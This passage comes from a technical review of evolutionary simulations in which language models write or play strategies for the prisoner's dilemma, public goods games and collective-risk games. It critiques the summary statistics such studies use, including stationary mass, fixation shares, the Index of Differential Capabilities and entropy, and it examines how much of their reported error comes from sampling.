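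The rare-entry chain gives yet another result for large populations. With 120 players and the Moran process, cooperation has practically all the stationary mass, whereas under replicator dynamics an all-aggressive population resists a small group of cooperators forever. The two results are compatible because the chain sets no limit on how long it takes for cooperation to spread by chance from a single player. In a population of 10,000, this would never happen in practice, so stationary mass can describe an outcome that no one would observe.

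### What happens when every payoff is ten times larger

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number λ does not change a game's incentives. Under replicator dynamics, it also leaves the resting points and paths unchanged, but the population moves along the paths λ times as fast. It has no effect on the Moran process if fitness is the payoff itself. In pairwise imitation, however, multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

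*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation* calculates the effect of payoff size in a population of 100 with four possible strategies: constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Players make a mistake in 5% of their moves, new strategies enter rarely, and β is 0.1. When payoffs are a hundredth of their normal size, the four strategies have similar stationary masses, with constant defection at 27%. Its mass rises to 61% at the normal size, 97% at ten times that size and almost 100% at a hundred times. Constant defection's mass was higher at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 combinations of population size, β and error rate tested.

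Five language models also played the same game live, choosing a move in each of ten rounds, with payoffs from 0.01 to 1,000 times the normal size. Each player's moves were labelled with the strategy they most resembled, and the table gives the percentage labelled as constant defection.

| | Smallest payoffs | Largest payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary calculation | 27 | 100 |
| Five models together | 44 | 28 |
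| GPT-5.4 Nano | 46 | 18 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49 | 52 |

Taken together, the models defected less as payoffs grew, which is the opposite of the calculated trend. But GPT and Grok account for that fall, and the other three models defected slightly more. The labels are also rough, since 64% of the games labelled as constant defection didn't match any of the four strategies exactly.

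The opposite trends don't refute the theory, because λ affects how strongly people respond to each other's results in the calculation, whereas in the experiment it affects how a model responds to the numbers in its prompt. A study that measures payoffs through live play and then applies pairwise imitation would mix the two effects, because changing the scale would change both the payoff table and the strength of selection.

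### Copying others or checking for oneself

In pairwise imitation, unlike in the Moran process, a player can decline to copy a strategy. But Foster and colleagues point out that the player still bases this decision on what the strategy earns for someone else, and that copying it may leave the player worse off.

Suppose eight people can each put one point into a pool, which is multiplied by 12 and shared equally. Each point contributed returns 1.5 points to everyone, including the contributor, so contributing always increases a person's own payoff. With four contributors, each person receives 6 points from the pool. The free riders keep all 6, while the contributors net 5 after subtracting the point they put in. A free rider who switched to contributing would net 6.5. But comparing payoffs within the group doesn't reveal this gain, because the free riders are ahead of the contributors, so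 imitation spreads free riding.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version of this result for both the Moran process and pairwise imitation. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mix, and random changes of strategy favour neither action, cooperators make up at most half the population on average in the long run. This limit doesn't apply to ChatGPT-4o's strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, because the cooperative ones earn more than the aggressive ones in most mixes.

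A rule called *introspection dynamics* can raise cooperation above the ceiling of one half. A player compares its current payoff with what it would earn by switching strategies, then switches with a probability given by the same formula as in pairwise imitation. In the researchers' calculations for groups of two to eight, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the settings where contributing raised a player's own payoff, and in none where it didn't.

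Introspection would fit a user who tries a new assistant on their own tasks before deciding, while pairwise imitation fits one who relies on a friend's report. The more realistic rule probably depends on how easy assistants are to test and whether a short trial would reveal how other people's assistants react.

### Six players or thirty

The difference between doing well and doing better than one's neighbours matters in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. An equal split of the target would be 20 units per player.

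The researchers treated each of five models as a strategy, without using attitudes or written programs. For each pair of models, they ran ten games for every possible division of the six seats at catastrophe risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. They used these games, and others with six copies of one model, to calculate what each model earns in each kind of group. They then simulated selection with pairwise imitation (β = 1) and rare newcomers, in populations of N agents who each play with five random others.

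| Risk | Largest stationary mass, N = 6 | Target reached, N = 6 | Largest stationary mass, N = 30 | Target reached, N = 30 | Target reached, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3-235B (89%) | 9% | Qwen3-235B (100%) | 0% | 76% |
| 50% | Qwen3-235B (66%) | 28% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% | 75% |
| 90% | Qwen3-235B (47%) | 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% | 76% |

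The success rates are averages over groups of six identical models, not results from mixed groups observed during selection. Each model is weighted by its stationary mass, except in the last column, where all models have equal weight.

With N = 6, the whole population plays in one group. All six players face the same pool and risk, so whoever contributes less always has the higher expected payoff, unless catastrophe is certain. Qwen tends to contribute less than the others in its group, mainly because it usually skips the last payment. Selection therefore favours it, even though all-Qwen groups never reached the target in these games. This resembles the situation that produces Foster and colleagues' ceiling, with low contributors in place of defectors.

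The payoffs at 90% risk show why a larger population reverses the result. Six Gemini players contribute almost exactly their equal share and earn 20 units each. When one Qwen player replaces one of them, the group often misses the target by a single payment. Qwen then earns 9.52 units on average, and the five Gemini players earn 9.16 each. With N = 6, Qwen lowers everyone's payoff, including its own, but still earns more than the Gemini players. It takes over the population 26% of the time, compared with a neutral baseline of 17%.

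Adding one more Gemini player to the population gives each Gemini player a one-in-six chance of playing in a group without Qwen and earning 20. Gemini's average rises to 10.97, while Qwen's stays at 9.52. In a population of 30, a Gemini player meets the lone Qwen player only 17% of the time and earns 18.13 on average. Qwen's chance of taking over is then practically zero.

At 90% risk, Gemini has the largest stationary mass from N = 7 onwards. At 50% risk, it first does so at N = 8, even though a lone Qwen player already earns less than the Gemini players at N = 7. The stationary mass also depends on every mix between one newcomer and a full takeover, and on the other three models.

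A model can end up with nearly all the stationary mass even if it almost never displaces some rivals directly, because other models can displace those rivals first. With N = 30 and a risk of 50%, a lone Gemini player takes over a population of Qwen players only about eight times in a million. But a lone Claude Haiku 4.5 player takes over the Qwen population 52% of the time, and a lone Gemini player then takes over the Claude population 87% of the time.

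At 10% risk, players lose much less on average by missing the target, and Qwen wins in both populations. With N = 30, a lone Qwen player starts slightly behind the Gemini players but gets ahead as its numbers grow. It has a 12% chance of taking over, compared with a baseline of 3%. Qwen still plays poorly here, because its groups earn 19.5 units per player when they could expect 36 by contributing nothing.

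### How firm these winners are

The researchers resampled the games 1,000 times and recalculated the results. For each combination of risk and population size, the same model won in at least 93% of the resamples. The success rates were less certain, and the 47% rate had a 95% interval of 37% to 61%. Resampling accounts for luck in the games, but it can't show what would have happened with a differently worded prompt.

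According to the main text, the winners change under weak selection or when a candidate is removed, but the supplement shows that this warning is too broad. With β = 0.1, GPT-5.6 Luna replaces Qwen in the lead only for N = 6 at 50% and 90% risk, and the margin is narrow. No model has more than 34% of the stationary mass for N = 6 at any risk, so none is a clear winner. With N = 30, Gemini still leads at 50% and 90% risk, with 66% and 79% of the mass.

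When the researchers removed the models one at a time, the winner changed only if they removed the winner itself. Removing a losing model could also have changed the winner, because a population can pass through one model on its way to another. Removing the winner can greatly change how often groups reach the target. With N = 6 and a risk of 50%, leaving out Qwen raises the share of groups that reach it from 28% to 85%.

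Stronger selection made outcomes in the small population even worse. At β = 10, Qwen had at least 99% of the stationary mass at every risk, and groups reached the target in at most 1% of cases. If users compare themselves only with people in their own group, responding more reliably to payoff differences would therefore make the result worse for everyone.

### Groups of four or sixty-four

Willis and colleagues kept the population fixed at 512 users in their 2026 study and changed the size of the groups. Each user started with one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, selfish or collective. The assistants played programs from libraries of 512 strategies for each model and attitude, in three games of 20 rounds:

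- In the *public goods game*, contributions double and everyone in the group gets an equal share.
- In the *collective-risk game*, everyone gets a bonus of 2 points in each round where at least half the group contributes 1 point.
- In the *common-pool game*, players harvest a stock that regrows, and can take either a modest amount or twice as much.

In each generation, the simulation formed random groups until every user had played four games. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user from the whole population and decided whether to copy that user's model and attitude. A user's model and attitude also each had a 0.25% chance of being replaced at random. Because new types kept entering, the population never reached fixation. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

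Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff on a scale where 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Larger groups led to much worse results in all three games, whereas a larger population led to better results in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* at moderate and high risk. These findings are compatible because group size and population size have different effects. When the population grows, more users are outside a selfish player's group, where they escape the harm it does and can then outperform it. A larger group spreads the harm of each selfish act across more people, so the player who causes it suffers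 less of it.

The users' attitudes explain only part of the welfare results. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, and they were split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's selfish strategies managed the stock well in small groups. When Willis and colleagues raised β from 1 to 4, the share of collective users fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94% because even more users adopted Gemini.

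In all three games, large groups had lower welfare than small groups at both β = 0.25 and β = 4. In the public goods game, welfare fell from 71% in groups of four to 19% in groups of 64 at β = 0.25, and from 49% to 1% at β = 4.

Both studies used β = 1 for their main results, but selection was far weaker in the one by Willis and colleagues. They scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so even a user with the lowest possible payoff copies one with the highest only 73% of the time. Payoffs in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* run from 0 to 40 units, so its β would be about 40 on the scale that Willis and colleagues used.

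### Does selection between groups protect cooperation?

Willis and colleagues suggest that *group selection* probably kept more users collective in the small groups. Selfish players may earn more than others in their own group, but a group of cooperative players can earn more than a group of selfish ones. If this difference between groups is large enough, cooperation can spread even though cooperative players earn less than selfish ones in every mixed group.

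Group selection requires differences between groups, and randomly formed groups differ more when they are small. If 40% of users are collective, the share in a group of four typically differs from 40% by about 24 percentage points, compared with 6 in a group of 64. About one in 40 groups of four would contain only collective users, while a group of 64 almost never would.

But different groups alone aren't enough for selection to favor contributors. Suppose that in the public goods game every assistant either always contributes or never does. When groups form at random, both types benefit equally, on average, from what others contribute. A contributor also gets back part of the point it puts in, 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. So it earns 0.50 or 0.97 points less per round than a free rider, and selection would work against it at either size.

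Collective users probably survived in the small groups because their assistants reacted to what other players did. Many of the collective strategies keep contributing only while enough other players do. In a group of four, one free rider makes up a third of the other players each contributor sees, so it can end cooperation and lose the benefits itself. In a group of 64, one free rider would barely change the share of players contributing.

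Group size also changes the incentives in the other two games. In the collective-risk game, a contribution benefits the player who makes it only if it brings the group exactly to the threshold. If each of the other players contributes with probability one half, the chance of this is 38% in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, players in small groups bear much more of the damage they do, because taking the larger harvest removes an extra 12.5% of the stock in a group of four but only 0.8% in a group of 64.

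One of the study's checks supports this explanation. If users play only a few games per generation, some collective users happen to meet mostly other collective users, and their high payoffs attract imitators. More games should average out that luck. But when Willis and colleagues raised the number of games from 4 to 16, welfare in the small groups barely changed, falling from 65% to 63% in the public goods game and from 91% to 90% in the common-pool game. Luck in the draw of groups therefore can't be the main reason for the difference. To separate group selection from incentives, researchers could multiply contributions by 32 in groups of 64, so that a contributor gets back the same 0.50 points as in a group of four.

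An experiment cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives more direct evidence that group selection can work when researchers build it into the process. In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026), the agents' evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. A company that keeps or replaces whole teams of agents according to the team's results would be closer to group selection, while users who each copy whichever single assistant earns most would be closer to individual selection.

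## What the equilibrium numbers measure and what they hide

Each of the Moran studies runs thousands of simulated populations and summarizes them in a few numbers. Most readers will see only claims based on those numbers, such as that cooperation wins in ten of twelve conditions. Some of the numbers are much less informative than they look. Two libraries can score almost the same on one of them while producing very different populations.

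### Shares and their baselines

In Zúñiga Bolívar's equilibrium results for Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default strategies, 14% of runs from the balanced mix ended all aggressive, 42% all cooperative and 45% all neutral. These figures apply only to the starting mix, copying rule and population size used in those runs.

Gemini's aggressive strategies finished 19 percentage points below their neutral baseline from 4:4:4 and 31 points below it from 8:2:2, which might suggest that they do worse as a majority. But even a constant payoff disadvantage produces different gaps at different starting mixes. If everyone else always earns r times as much as an aggressor, the fixation formula simplifies to

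φᵢ = (rⁱ − 1) / (rᴺ − 1).

With r = 1.19 and twelve players, aggression finishes 19 points below its baseline from four aggressors and 24 points below it from eight.

Solving the formula for r makes the two results comparable. Gemini's two shares correspond to constant leads of 19% and 26% for the other attitudes. ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies also had a 14% aggressive share from the balanced mix, which corresponds to a 19% lead, but their share from 8:2:2 was 66%, which corresponds to a lead of less than 1%. So being in the majority greatly helps ChatGPT-4o's aggressors but not Gemini's. Real leads vary as the mix changes, so r is only a rough average over a run.

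### Counting cooperative wins

The main claim of the May study is that the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, starting from the balanced mix without noise. In three of those ten, it beat the neutral attitude by one percentage point. If two attitudes are equally successful and share nearly all of 500 runs, chance typically produces a gap of about four points and sometimes one of nine. Only three of the ten wins were by more than nine points.

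Those three came from Gemini 2.5 Flash under Prose and Refine and from GPT-5.4 Mini under Refine, where the cooperative attitude won 70% of runs and the neutral one 26%. In all three libraries, the two attitudes clearly play differently. GPT's cooperative strategies, for example, earn 2.85 points a round against each other but 2.31 against neutral strategies. In most of the other libraries, the two attitudes earn almost the same, so the winner is close to random. The cooperative attitude won seven of the nine remaining combinations. If a fair coin decided each one, it would win at least seven about 9% of the time.

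The August study of Chinese models found a cooperative win in six of twelve combinations, as many as coin tosses would produce on average. Zúñiga Bolívar then reran the populations using a second model's translations of about a tenth of each library. The most frequent winner changed in five combinations, always between cooperative and neutral, and the number of cooperative wins rose from six to nine. P_A never changed by more than four points. The May count had also risen, from nine to ten, after the two incomplete Gemini libraries were corrected.

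P_A is therefore a better summary, and P_C + P_N gives the same information because the three shares add up to 100%. Counting the most frequent winner can also make aggression look stronger than it is. Under the Default prompt with noise, DeepSeek V4 Pro's balanced populations ended all aggressive in 42% of runs, all cooperative in 29% and all neutral in 30%. Aggression was the most frequent winner even though most runs ended without it, because those runs were split between cooperation and neutrality.

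*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating *clone-invariant* if adding a copy of an existing strategy leaves all the ratings unchanged. Adding a copy can change the count of wins, but it doesn't change P_A as long as the number of aggressors at the start stays the same, because it makes no difference to the aggressors whether their eight opponents have one label or two.

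One drawback of adding P_C and P_N is that the sum combines strategies that punish defection with strategies that might not. Unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players and then lose to defectors. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains that occasional mistakes make this replacement easier, because unconditional cooperators avoid feuds. A simulation that stops at fixation would treat a population of unconditional cooperators as equal to one of tit-for-tat players, although only the tit-for-tat players can defend themselves against defectors.

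### The Index of Differential Capabilities

Zúñiga Bolívar introduced the Index of Differential Capabilities (ICD) to compare what aggressive and cooperative strategies earn:

ICD = ū(A) / ū(C), where ū(k) = [u(k, A) + u(k, C) + u(k, N)] / 3.

Here u(k, j) is the average payoff of attitude k against attitude j. An index of 1 means the two attitudes earn the same on average, and a lower value means the cooperative one earns more. The index averages over all three kinds of opponent, although the May paper describes it as a head-to-head gap. ChatGPT-4o's index is well below 1 even though its aggressive strategies outscore its cooperative ones when they meet.

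The table shows the payoffs behind the index for two Default libraries without noise.

| Library | Row player | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Aggressive | 1.99 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cooperative | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

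The index is 0.82 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.81 for Gemini, and aggression took over in 14% of runs from the balanced mix for both libraries. From the 8:2:2 mix, however, it took over in 66% of ChatGPT-4o's runs and 36% of Gemini's.

The difference comes from the first column. Against an aggressive opponent, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earn more than its cooperative ones, while Gemini's earn less. An aggressive majority therefore helps aggressive strategies in the ChatGPT-4o population but not in the Gemini population. The index can't show this because it averages the first column with two others in which cooperation does better.

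Sampling error probably exaggerates the contrast between the two libraries, since the ChatGPT-4o shares come from only 100 runs. Under the two-type formula, aggressive agents take over 61% and 42% of the time from the 8:2:2 mix, a gap of about 20 points instead of the 30 in the runs. From the balanced mix, the formula gives 21% and 13%, so the matching 14% results may be a coincidence. With either set of figures, the two libraries behave less alike than their indices suggest.

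Other libraries show the same pattern. Across the three studies, 11 of the 30 libraries have an index between 0.80 and 0.83, but aggressive strategies took over in 12% to 24% of runs from the balanced mix and 35% to 70% from 8:2:2, depending on the library. The index can also rank two libraries in the opposite order to their takeover rates. GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies have a lower index than Claude Sonnet 4.6's (0.45 against 0.60), which suggests weaker aggression, but from 8:2:2 aggression took over in 22% of GPT's runs and 12% of Claude's.

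The index works better for the balanced mix because it gives each type of opponent equal weight. For the 8:2:2 mix, it would be more sensible to give aggressive opponents a weight of two-thirds and each of the other two types one-sixth. The index would then be 0.95 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.82 for Gemini, which at least puts them in the right order. But the mix keeps changing during a run, so no fixed set of weights is right throughout.

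Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, worked out when an equally weighted average is enough. They assumed a large population and weak selection. If new types enter often, the mix stays nearly even, and a type becomes more common than average if its mean payoff against all types is above the population's mean. If new types enter rarely, usually no more than two types are present at once. Aggression then does better against cooperation if

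u(A, A) + u(A, C) > u(C, A) + u(C, C).

The left side falls short by 0.65 points for ChatGPT-4o and by 1.00 for Gemini. This comparison separates the two libraries because it gives more weight to how each type scores against itself. The language-model studies have small populations, strong selection and no new types, so neither condition applies exactly. The second is the closer match because their runs also pass through lopsided mixes on the way to fixation.

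*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides another example, from live play. It measured six models' payoffs when all were equally common, and again after replicator dynamics had changed the mix over 1,000 steps. In a public goods game where players could agree on binding payments, a small Qwen model had the second-highest payoff in the even mix and the second-lowest after the 1,000 steps.

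The index also depends on which attitudes the researchers included. Qwen3-Max's cooperative and neutral Default strategies play almost identically, but with both included, there are two opponents against which cooperation earns 3 points. Leaving out the neutral attitude raises the index from 0.43 to 0.50, even though the aggressive and cooperative strategies don't change. This increase makes little sense if the index describes a model's ability to write aggressive strategies.

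Marris and colleagues propose a rating that avoids this problem. They find a stable pattern of play and rate each strategy by how much a player would lose by switching to it. Adding copies of a strategy doesn't affect the result. The method would suit a ranking of many models, but it wouldn't show how often aggression takes over when a population starts from a particular mix.

### How distinct and how varied the strategies are

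Two further measures describe the strategies themselves. *Attitude separation* is the average cooperation rate of the cooperative strategies minus that of the aggressive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default library has rates of 0.88 and 0.56, so its separation is 0.32. Qwen3-Max's Default library has the highest separation in the two 2026 prisoner's dilemma studies, at 0.67.

The separation is higher when cooperative strategies fail to retaliate against defectors, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean that the model distinguishes more clearly between the attitudes. Qwen's cooperative strategies play like tit-for-tat and its aggressive ones always defect, and it's hard to imagine a clearer distinction. Yet the separation is only 0.67, because tit-for-tat stops cooperating when it meets a defector. If the cooperative strategies cooperated unconditionally, the separation would rise to 1, but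 aggressors could exploit them in every round.

Separation is also a poor predictor of which strategies win. GLM-5.1's Prose strategies and GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies have separations of 0.62 and 0.63, yet aggressive strategies took over from 8:2:2 in 70% of GLM's runs and 22% of GPT's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a separation of 0.56 under both Default and Prose, but its takeover rates were 12% and 32%.

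The *entropy of cooperation rates* measures variety within an attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar sorts the 25 strategies into ten equal bins by how often they cooperate, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of strategies in bin i. The result is 0 if all the strategies are in one bin and 2.30 if they are spread evenly over ten. The published figures average this over the three attitudes. They range from 0.00 for Qwen3-Max under Default to 1.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 under Refine.

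Entropy ignores how far apart the bins are. A library in which half the strategies cooperate 5% of the time and half 95% has the same entropy as one split evenly between 55% and 65%. Strategies can also differ when the entropy is zero, so Qwen's library could contain both tit-for-tat and strategies that never forgive a defection.

Small samples also make a library look less varied than it is. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) shows that the formula underestimates entropy by about (K − 1)/2N on average, where K is the number of bins the model's strategies can fall into and N is the sample size. With 25 strategies, the shortfall is about 0.18 for a model that uses all ten bins and 0.02 for one that uses two. The published figures therefore understate the gap between more and less varied libraries.

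Willis and colleagues (2026) compare strategies by how they respond to each of 5,461 possible histories of a short four-player game. This can distinguish strategies that cooperation rates can't. Suppose one strategy cooperates if at least two of its three opponents cooperated in the previous round, and another cooperates if fewer than two did. After the first round, the two strategies cooperate in the same number of histories, but they always make opposite choices.

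Willis and colleagues measure separation as the distance between the average collective strategy and the average selfish one, divided by the typical spread within each set. In the common-pool game, separation was 1.4 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which means Gemini's two averages were closer to each other than a typical strategy was to its own set's average. This measure better describes what a prompt does to a model, but readers still need a payoff table to see which strategies would spread.

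### How good the outcome is for everyone

Populations with the same aggressive label can fare differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive Default strategies cooperate in 41% of their moves against each other, while Qwen3-Max's never do. Gemini's cooperation rate and average payoff of 1.99 imply that both players cooperate in about 25% of rounds, only one does in 33%, and neither does in 42%.

The cooperative label can be just as misleading. According to the noisy payoffs that Willis and colleagues published, a user would score slightly higher in an all-aggressive population of ChatGPT-4o's Refine strategies (2.18 points a round) than in an all-cooperative population of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Default strategies (2.07).

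*Welfare*, the total payoff, measures this directly. The percentages that Willis and colleagues report for their group games are *welfare efficiency* scores. On the same scale, Gemini's all-aggressive population would score 50%, because total payoffs in the two-player prisoner's dilemma range from 1 to 3 points per player.

In other games, a welfare efficiency above 0% doesn't necessarily mean that players cooperated. In the collective-risk game, each player gets a 2-point bonus if at least half the group gives up 1 point. The worst total comes from falling one contributor short, because many players then give up a point without getting the bonus. In a group of 64, that total is 33 points and the best possible is 160. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, which is a welfare efficiency of 24%. The evolved populations reached 23% in groups of 64, about what they would have earned if nobody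 had contributed.

Tewolde and colleagues avoid this confusion by using a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. With repeated games, the average payoff rose from 0.59 in the even mix to 0.99 after replicator dynamics. Without repetition or any other mechanism to support cooperation, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

More cooperation doesn't always mean more welfare, because producing it can use up more payoff than it adds. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, studied populations of 50 in which players could give up payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward produced higher welfare in most cases after costs were subtracted. When an outside institution provided rewards inefficiently, welfare was highest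 with only about half the players cooperating. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) argues that models of such incentives still largely leave out welfare.

In the language-model studies of the prisoner's dilemma, no outside party funds incentives, and each extra cooperative move raises the round's total payoff. The first cooperator raises it from 2 points to 5, and the second from 5 to 6. Welfare therefore rises with cooperation within a round, but not in proportion, which is another reason to report payoffs as well as cooperation rates.

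### A minimum set of results

A study of this kind should publish the full payoff table, the equilibrium shares beside their baselines, and the welfare of the resulting populations. The payoff table should include the neutral attitude's own payoffs, which both studies by Zúñiga Bolívar leave out. Readers could then calculate the outcome from any starting mix. Reporting shares from more than one starting mix would also help, since the balanced mix alone wouldn't have revealed the difference between ChatGPT-4o and Gemini.

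The table does this for four Default libraries without noise. The last two columns give points per player per round, on a scale from 1 for constant defection to 3 for full cooperation. The final column averages the payoffs of the single-type populations, weighted by how often runs from 8:2:2 ended in each.

| Library | ICD | All aggressive, from 4:4:4 (baseline 33%) | All aggressive, from 8:2:2 (baseline 67%) | Payoff if all aggressive | Expected final payoff, from 8:2:2 |
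|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.82 | 14% | 66% | 1.81 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 14% | 36% | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 9% | 37% | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.43 | 1% | 19% | 1.00 | 2.62 |

Starting from an 8:2:2 mix, aggression takes over about equally often with Gemini's and DeepSeek's strategies, but players end up earning 0.26 more points per round in Gemini's populations. Qwen's aggressors take over only about half as often as Gemini's, yet the expected payoff is almost the same because Qwen's takeovers reduce payoffs far more. Someone who mainly wants to prevent aggressive takeovers would choose Qwen's strategies, but someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome might prefer Gemini's.

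## Sampling error in a single model's result

From a starting mix of 8:2:2, Qwen3-Max's aggressive Default strategies took over in 19% of simulated populations. Anyone who repeated the whole study would get a somewhat different figure. The published error estimates measure how much the figure would change if someone reran the simulations with the same 75 strategies, but not how much it would change if the model also wrote new ones.

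### Where chance enters

Chance affects the result at six points. For each, the table lists what to repeat to measure the variation, and whether the error of about 2.2 percentage points that Zúñiga Bolívar gives in both 2026 studies includes it.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | Part of the 2.2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | The Moran process, with the same library | Yes |
| Matches | The matches, with the same library | Yes, because every run plays new ones |
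| Strategies | The request for 25 strategies per attitude | No |
| Prompt wording | The request, in different words | No |
| Translation into code | The translation of the same prose | No |
| Model version | The whole study, at a later date | No |

Willis and colleagues published their 2025 shares without any error estimate.

The same change in wording can affect models differently. In the collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution from 18.4 of its 40 units to 34.7, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's stayed at 20.0. One of two further rewordings lowered Grok 4.20's contribution from 35.1 to 20.6 and barely affected the other models.

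The best evidence on translation is Zúñiga Bolívar's rerun with a second translator, in which the published shares changed by 1.8 points on average. But two sets of 500 runs would differ by about 2.2 points on average even with the same translations, so the rerun found no effect beyond simulation error. It also changed only a tenth of each library, so it is a weak test of what a completely new translation would do.

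The model itself can change too. Zúñiga Bolívar reached the Chinese models through OpenRouter, a gateway that doesn't let users control which hardware runs a model or how far the host has compressed it. A library generated six months later under the same model name could therefore come from a slightly different system.

### Simulation error

A run either ends all aggressive or it doesn't, so counting aggressive endings is like counting heads from a biased coin. If P is the true share and R is the number of runs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true share, is

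√(P(1 − P) / R).

With P at 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 runs and 2.2 for 500, the largest values the formula can give for those numbers of runs. For the 1% of balanced Qwen3-Max populations that ended all aggressive, it is 0.4 points. For the 66% that Willis and colleagues found with ChatGPT-4o in 100 runs, it is 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the ChatGPT-4o result runs from 57% to 75%.

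Halving the error takes four times as many runs, which requires only more computing time. Solving the equations for the population instead of simulating it removes almost all of the error.

### Why 500 runs are not 500 samples

Suppose a pollster wants to know what a city thinks and phones 25 residents 20 times each. The pollster has 500 answers but knows the views of only 25 people. In statistics, *pseudoreplication* means treating repeated measurements of the same subjects as if each came from a new subject.

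The 25 strategies for each attitude are the residents in this comparison. Running 500 populations instead of 100, or repeating the tournament 20 times, measures more precisely how these particular strategies fare, but it gives no information about the strategies the model would have written if asked again.

The usual error estimate depends little on the library, as an accident in the May study shows. Zúñiga Bolívar first ran 500 simulations for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the incomplete Refine library, which had 7 strategies. The formula above gives the same simulation error for 7 strategies as for 75, but with the full library the most frequent winner changed from neutral to cooperative, and the Index of Differential Capabilities rose to 0.925, the highest in the study. In the corrected paper, Zúñiga Bolívar says that the verdicts apply only to the libraries generated for the study, because it tested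 no alternatives.

### How large library error can be

Neither Zúñiga Bolívar nor Willis and colleagues measured library error, but a simple example gives an idea of its size. Suppose a model writes only constant defection and tit-for-tat, as Qwen3-Max does under Default, except that one in ten of its cooperative strategies cooperates unconditionally. An aggressor earns 5 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, compared with about 1 against tit-for-tat.

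A library of 25 cooperative strategies would contain two or three unconditional cooperators on average, but the number would vary. The table shows how often each number would occur and what the two-type fixation formula gives for each in a population of eight aggressors and four cooperators.

| Unconditional cooperators among 25 | Share of libraries | Aggression takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 20% |
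| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 27% | 30% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 14% | 44% |
| 5 | 6% | 51% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 59% or more |

With a very large library of strategies, exactly a tenth of the cooperative ones would be unconditional, and aggression would take over in 33% of runs. A researcher whose library has 25 strategies could easily get 25% or 44% instead, even with a perfect simulation. The standard deviation of the results across libraries is about 10 points, nearly five times the simulation error for 500 runs.

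The two errors are independent, so their squares add up:

total error² = library error² + simulation error².

| Cooperative strategies | Simulated runs | Library error | Simulation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 25 | 500 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 25 | Solved exactly | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

In this example, going from 100 runs to 500 barely improves the estimate, while quadrupling the number of strategies improves it a lot. The 500 runs tell us about as much about the model as 23 runs would if each used a completely new library.

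A 95% interval based on the 500 runs alone would contain the correct figure of 33% only about a third of the time.

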